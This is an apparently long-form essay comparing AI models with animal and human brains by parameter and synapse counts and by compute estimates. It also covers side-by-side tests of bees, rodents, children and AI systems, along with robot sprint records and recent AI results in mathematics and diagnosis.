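The figure for brains comes from Thomas Bartol and co-workers, who in 2015 used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a few places, one nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had received the same signals, so they should have been equally strong, and their sizes were almost identical. The researchers calculated from the small differences within these pairs that synapses there come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Specifying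 one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits.

A later study by the same group found only 2.7 bits per synapse in another part of the hippocampus, so 4.7 may be too high for the brain as a whole. Bartol's figure is also based on the number of states a synapse could take, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could give back. It is fairer to compare Bartol's figure with the number of states a parameter can take. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, its weights are in a four-bit format, which allows 16 values. Four bits is close to 4.7, so on this measure the brain's advantage in storage comes almost entirely from having more connections.

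At launch, K3 generated 62 tokens a second. At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, running K3 took 2 × 104 billion × 62, or 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 78 times higher, but his range runs from 10¹³ FLOP/s, slightly less than K3's rate, to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 7,800 times K3's rate.

The figure for K3 also depends on what counts as one model. It covers a single conversation, but Moonshot's servers run many at once. Seventy-eight conversations would together match Carlsmith's estimate for the brain's computation, but this wouldn't make any of them more capable.

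Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

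Against the 10²⁴ FLOP of Cotra's lifetime anchor, a model trained with 10²⁶ has used a hundred times more computation to learn than a person does in thirty years. Carlsmith's range stretches this to anything from parity to 10,000 times more. (Multiplied by Cotra's factor of 300, the anchor comes to three times Kaplan's ceiling.)

A model is much smaller than a human brain in connections and storage, and probably smaller in running speed. It is larger in training computation, because developers train it on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A forecaster who expects ability to follow the number of connections would conclude that models still need to grow much larger, while one who expects it to follow training computation would conclude that they passed the human level some time ago and are using the computation badly.

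### Whether a parameter is like a synapse

The first two rows of the table treat a parameter as the counterpart of a synapse. Developers encourage this comparison. When presenting K3, a Moonshot representative compared parameters to neural connections in the human brain (Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*).

David Beniaguev's networks for imitating a single cortical neuron suggest that a synapse corresponds to far more than one parameter. The networks use about 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, which at two FLOP per weight implies around five million weights for each neuron. At that rate, K3 has enough parameters for 560,000 neurons, compared with nearly a million in a honeybee.

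This overstates the gap. Most of those five million weights describe how a cell of that type responds to its inputs, which varies little between cells. A simulation could use one copy for every cell of the type and store only the synaptic strengths separately. Beniaguev's result is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of how much computation a brain does, but it is little evidence of how much a brain has learned, which the count of connections is meant to measure.

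Sharing can also make a parameter worth more than a synapse. The part of K3 that processes images has 401 million parameters and applies the same ones to every patch of a picture. A brain can't reuse a synapse at different places in the visual field, so it needs separate synapses for each place. For a picture with 1,000 patches, doing the same job without sharing would take 401 billion connections.

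Most synapses are idle at any moment, so K3's parameters shouldn't count for less just because it uses less than 4 percent of them for any one token. In the sixteen milliseconds that K3 takes to write a token, a synapse that carries between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second has at most a 1.6 percent chance of carrying one. Over a second of writing, K3 uses each parameter about 2.3 times on average, which is surprisingly close to the synapse's rate. Idle parameters also hold knowledge. Li found that, among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict recall of facts better than active parameters do. Total parameters are therefore the better match for synapses when comparing what systems have stored, and active parameters are better when comparing how much they compute.

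### Two readings of the gap

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks large language models store knowledge more efficiently than brains. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the brain has 100 trillion connections and these models have at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that such models may therefore have a much better learning algorithm than people do. Taken literally, his figures imply that GPT-4 stores at least 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain does.

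An older estimate of human memory supports the same conclusion. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult has retained about a billion bits, based on tests of how well people remember text, pictures and other material. At 2 bits per parameter, K3 has room for 5,600 times as much.

But a billion bits would fill only about one part in 470,000 of the brain's storage, even at the low synapse count. Much of the rest presumably holds things that memory tests do not pick up, such as how to recognise a face from the side or walk over loose stones. Hinton's comparison counts all the synapses but only the knowledge a person can put into words, so it makes the brain look less efficient than it is.

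Packing more facts into each connection doesn't require a better algorithm either. Hinton himself had pointed out in a 2014 Reddit Q&A that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for only about 10⁹ seconds. That is 100,000 synapses for every second of experience, so a brain has little need to conserve connections. A model has far more data per connection. With K3's active parameters, 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to train on 160 trillion tokens, or 57 for each parameter the model stores. It therefore has to compress what it learns, and may be better than a brain at compressing but worse at learning from a few examples.

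Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2024 he estimated that a house cat has 800 million neurons with about 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all, about the number of parameters in the largest language models at the time. Yet a cat understands the physical world and plans complicated movements much better than those models could. LeCun concluded that AI lacks something conceptually important that making models larger would not provide.

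The argument works only if the model is at least as large as the cat's brain, since otherwise size could explain the difference. Whether K3 is that large depends on the number of synapses per neuron, which is uncertain. LeCun's count assumes 2,000, which gives K3 1.75 times as many connections as the cat. The IBM paper assumed about 8,000, which gives K3 less than half as many.

Another, simpler explanation than a missing concept is the difference in experience. A cat learns by moving around and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns mostly from text. LeCun himself has emphasized this difference, estimating that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large model. A network with a cat's number of connections and a cat's experience might do much better at a cat's tasks, but we can't tell from K3's size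 whether it would.

Hinton and LeCun disagree less than they seem to, because Hinton is talking about facts and LeCun about dealing with the physical world. The number of parameters is a much better guide to how many facts a model can recall than to its skills in general. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant change in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall. On reasoning tests, by contrast, "Densing Law of LLMs" reports that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. That rate is disputed, but if it is even roughly right, a model released a year later needs only about a tenth as many parameters to reach the same reasoning score, but just as many to recall the same facts.

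## Testing AI, animals and humans on the same tasks

Counting parameters cannot show whether a model is as capable as an animal of similar size. For that, researchers have to give both the same task, and four choices decide whether the test is fair:

- **Input.** Both should see the same thing. In the 2025 Mouse vs. AI contest, programs steered by greyscale pictures of 86 by 155 pixels, a resolution chosen to match a mouse's eyesight, as Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*.
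- **Prior knowledge.** A model may have trained on thousands of similar problems, and evolution may have prepared the animal for them.
- **Motivation.** An animal that isn't hungry may know the answer and not bother to give it.
- **Effort.** The computation has to cover the same piece of work on both sides.

### Bees against an image classifier

Cotra claimed that vision models are about as capable as bees and use a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, who posts as guicost, checked this during an internship at Open Philanthropy. The task was few-shot image classification, or sorting new images into categories after seeing one or a few examples of each.

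The bees' results come from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and co-workers. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then entered a chamber where it could see four more. A tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. The bees practised with identical pictures for three days and earned about 80 rewards each. They then had to find a different picture from the same category as the sample: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. They chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

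AI researchers usually test models on five categories, which is harder than four. Shor estimated the bees' score on five categories by imagining one yes-or-no detector per category, each with the same error rate, so a fifth category adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each detector errs 21 percent of the time and the bee picks at random among the categories that get a "yes", or among all of them if none does. The bee would then score 60 percent with four categories and 54 percent with five, close to Shor's figure of 55. A small vision model that Kwonjoon Lee and co-workers published in 2019 scored 72.8 percent on five categories. Shor chose it because it was the weakest model on the list and so the closest to the bees.

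Shor worked out the cost of a bee's choice with Carlsmith's formula for the human brain:

- Synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
- Firing decisions: 10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
- The third of the brain that handles visual learning: about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
- Five seconds per choice: 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

Shor estimated the model's computation from that of a larger network, which has 18 layers and takes 5 × 10⁸ FLOP to process a picture 112 pixels wide. Scaling down to the model's 12 layers and 32-pixel-wide pictures gives 5 × 10⁸ × 12/18 × (32/112)², or about 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP. (The published figure is 2 × 10⁷ because Shor's formula has 122 in place of 112.) The bee therefore uses about a thousand times as much computation as the model.

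Shor chose the five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". Ten bees made about two visits each in a ten-minute test, so a visit lasted at most 30 seconds. The gap is proportional to the time the bee needed, so it would be 6,000-fold at the full 30 seconds and 100-fold at half a second. Even if five seconds is right, Carlsmith's ranges for spikes and neurons put the gap anywhere between 17-fold and 90,000-fold.

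Shor's estimate of the model's compute is a bigger problem. The larger network shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height before doing most of its computation, but Lee's runs its first three layers at full size and has wider layers later on. Scaling by depth and picture size leaves out these differences. Counting the operations layer by layer from the published design gives about 10⁹ FLOP, about fifty times Shor's figure, which reduces the gap between the bee and the model to a factor of about 20. The bee also looks at four pictures during its five seconds, while the model's figure covers one. Adjusting for that reduces the gap to a factor of about five, well within the uncertainty in the bee's figure.

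Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison on other grounds. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge depth, whereas the model only classifies images. Bees might also cope better with unfamiliar kinds of image, and some may have recognised the right picture and flown elsewhere. Shah roughly guessed that these points account for a factor of 50. Adjusting Shor's numbers by that factor would mean that advanced AI needs about 20 times less computation than a human brain, rather than 1,000 times less. If the original gap were only 20 times, the same adjustment would mean that AI needs 2.5 times as much computation as the brain.

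Shor found that a thousandfold advantage would move Cotra's median forecast from about 2050 to about 2035, but suggested moving it only to 2045. Even that change is too large, because the advantage may not exist.

Bees have a clearer advantage in sample efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given performance. Lee's model had trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures from other categories before its test. The bees had about 80 rewards each, all for finding identical pictures, and could still match pictures by category. Evolution may have given them a head start, but they did no better on flowers than on landscapes, so familiarity with flowers probably didn't help much.

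The bees' 60 percent score may also understate what they had learned, because they scored no higher when the pictures were identical. Shor blames their eyesight and estimates that each picture looked to the bee like an image of 20 by 20 pixels. But bees sweep past a pattern and combine successive views, so a single still image does not quite capture what they see. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* simulates this process with five overlapping patches per scan.

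### Animal experiments rebuilt in software

Other researchers have given AI systems the tests that psychologists use on animals. The best-known collection is the Animal-AI environment, a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and coloured balls that stand for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes 900 tasks adapted from animal research. In one, food drops behind a wall and the player has to look for it there. Entrants to a 2019 competition knew which objects could appear but not what the tasks would be.

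In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave 40 of these tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their scores with those of 30 AI systems from the competition. The children earned on average 61 percent of the available points and the AI systems 34 percent, with the best system earning 49 percent. The two groups did about equally well at moving to visible food and choosing the larger portion. The children did much better when they had to go round an obstacle or remember a hidden object, and both groups did badly at using tools.

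The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and they had years of experience with real objects. Neither difference explains why the AI systems did much worse at walking up to food when the researchers changed the colour of the walls and floor. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the systems had learned shortcuts that depended on such details.

Language models did even worse on their first attempt. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which moved by writing short scripts such as "turn 90 degrees, go forward 10". The models managed some of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hard ones. They received only one picture per script, so a model that turned all the way round could miss food that was in view only during the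 turn, and they could write at most 30 scripts per task. Often a model lined up almost correctly and walked just past the food. The children could correct their course at every moment, so the result reflects clumsy controls as well as poor understanding.

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) used simpler controls and newer models, and got a very different result. It turned nine standard rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters. The model isn't told the goal and has to infer it from rewards, as a rat does. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7 percent of the time, compared with about 78.9 percent for rodents and 38 percent for random moves.

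That lead over the rodents is too small to rely on. Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published learning curves and counted each model's best result among three ways of drawing the map. Using only one way lowers the models' scores by 5 to 15 points, which could put Opus 4.7 behind the rodents. In the water maze, a mouse has to remember where a hidden platform is, but the map given to the models shows it.

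Scores on individual experiments are more informative. The radial arm maze has eight arms, four of them with food, and the animal has to collect all the food without going back to an arm it has emptied. Opus 4.7 did this every time, and rodents do it about 70 percent of the time. In the shuttle box, a signal warns of a shock and the animal has to move to the other side. Rats score about 70 percent, but most leading models scored only 10 to 40 percent. A simple program that stores a table of past rewards scored 100 percent in the shuttle box but failed every spatial maze.

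Model size did not predict the results either. Within one family of open models, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 68 percent and the 72-billion-parameter version 58.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Mouse vs. AI contest, the winning entry for robust navigation had only two layers for processing images and scored 95.4 percent, while a 24-layer network that Pham and colleagues tried scored 66 percent.

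Two learners can also reach similar scores in very different ways. In *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them, and AI agents were trained on the same task in a simulated copy. The mice got through uncaught 86 percent of the time and the agents about 80 percent. But the mice waited at the entrance, kept to the walls and visited 77 percent of the arena, while the agents headed for the goal and visited 21 percent. Mice learned to avoid the robot after one air blast, while the agents needed several.

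Han and colleagues say the agents lack an instinct for self-preservation. But part of the difference comes from the rewards. The agents gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for being caught, while a mouse's fear of a predator is presumably much stronger than its wish for a drink. Multiplying the penalty by 200 made the agents explore more and follow the walls. They started waiting at the entrance only when the researchers also penalised uncertainty.

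### Running

A 2024 review in *Science Robotics* concluded that animals run much better than robots, although engineered parts such as motors and sensors mostly equal or exceed their biological counterparts. According to the abstract quoted in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*, animals do better because their parts work together better.

Robots have since become faster than people over 100 metres. In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran the distance in 8.86 seconds in Beijing, as ABC News reported in *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that robot builders call sprinting the easy part of their work.

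People are slow for their size, so other mammals are a harder standard. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, built a four-legged robot that weighs 36 kilograms and reached 10.74 metres per second outdoors, which they believe is a record for its kind. They cite a formula that relates top speed to body mass across 171 species of mammal:

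speed in km/h = 25.5 × m^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 × m^−0.6)), where m is the mass in kilograms.

The estimated speed for a typical 36-kilogram mammal is about 60 km/h, or 16.6 metres per second. The robot, which weighs the same, runs at about two-thirds of that speed and was built for running straight ahead on flat ground.

### From beginner to best human

AI Impacts looked at the history of several tasks and found that in some games, AI took decades to get from the level of a weak human to that of the best. This is slower than brain size might suggest, since human brains differ little in size compared with the differences between species. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to better than any human, and Go programs took more than 30. Image classification went faster, taking about three years to go from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one.

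At the rate Alexander quoted, computing power grows at least ten-thousandfold in 49 years. That is far more than the 27-fold increase in neurons from a squirrel monkey to a human, yet it only took chess programs from the level of a human beginner to that of a champion. Beginners and champions differ much more in practice and talent than in number of neurons. A forecast that treats "human level" as a single point on a scale of brain size can therefore be off by decades, depending on which human is used for comparison.

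These histories are mostly about games, and they began when few people worked on AI. Progress in 2026 has been much faster in some fields. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. Counterexamples, which a program might find by searching, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

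AI also outperforms many professionals at diagnosis. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) gave simulated cases to its own system and to generalist physicians. Both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 percent. Generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the more ordinary emergency cases are a fairer comparison. On those, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

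The best models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 such questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), building on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Random errors alone could cause a drop that large, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get five questions in a row right 86 percent of the time. The models' errors, however, were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of them. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

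The best AI models solve problems that no mathematician had solved, but they misread pictures that most people find easy, and models from earlier in 2026 were worse than rats at avoiding a shock. No animal has this combination of strengths and weaknesses. Moravec noticed the pattern in the 1980s, when programs could already match adults at draughts but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving about. Animals that could not see, move and avoid danger left no descendants, so every living species does these things well, and only humans also do mathematics. Developers have built these abilities into AI in nearly the opposite order, because text is plentiful and a computer can check a proof far more easily than it can check whether a robot has crossed a stream sensibly.

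An animal also uses one brain for every task, while the AI results come from separate systems. The robot that beat Bolt's record, for example, cannot diagnose a patient. Even a single language model can beat a rat in one maze and lose to it on another test, so the animal it most resembles depends on the test.
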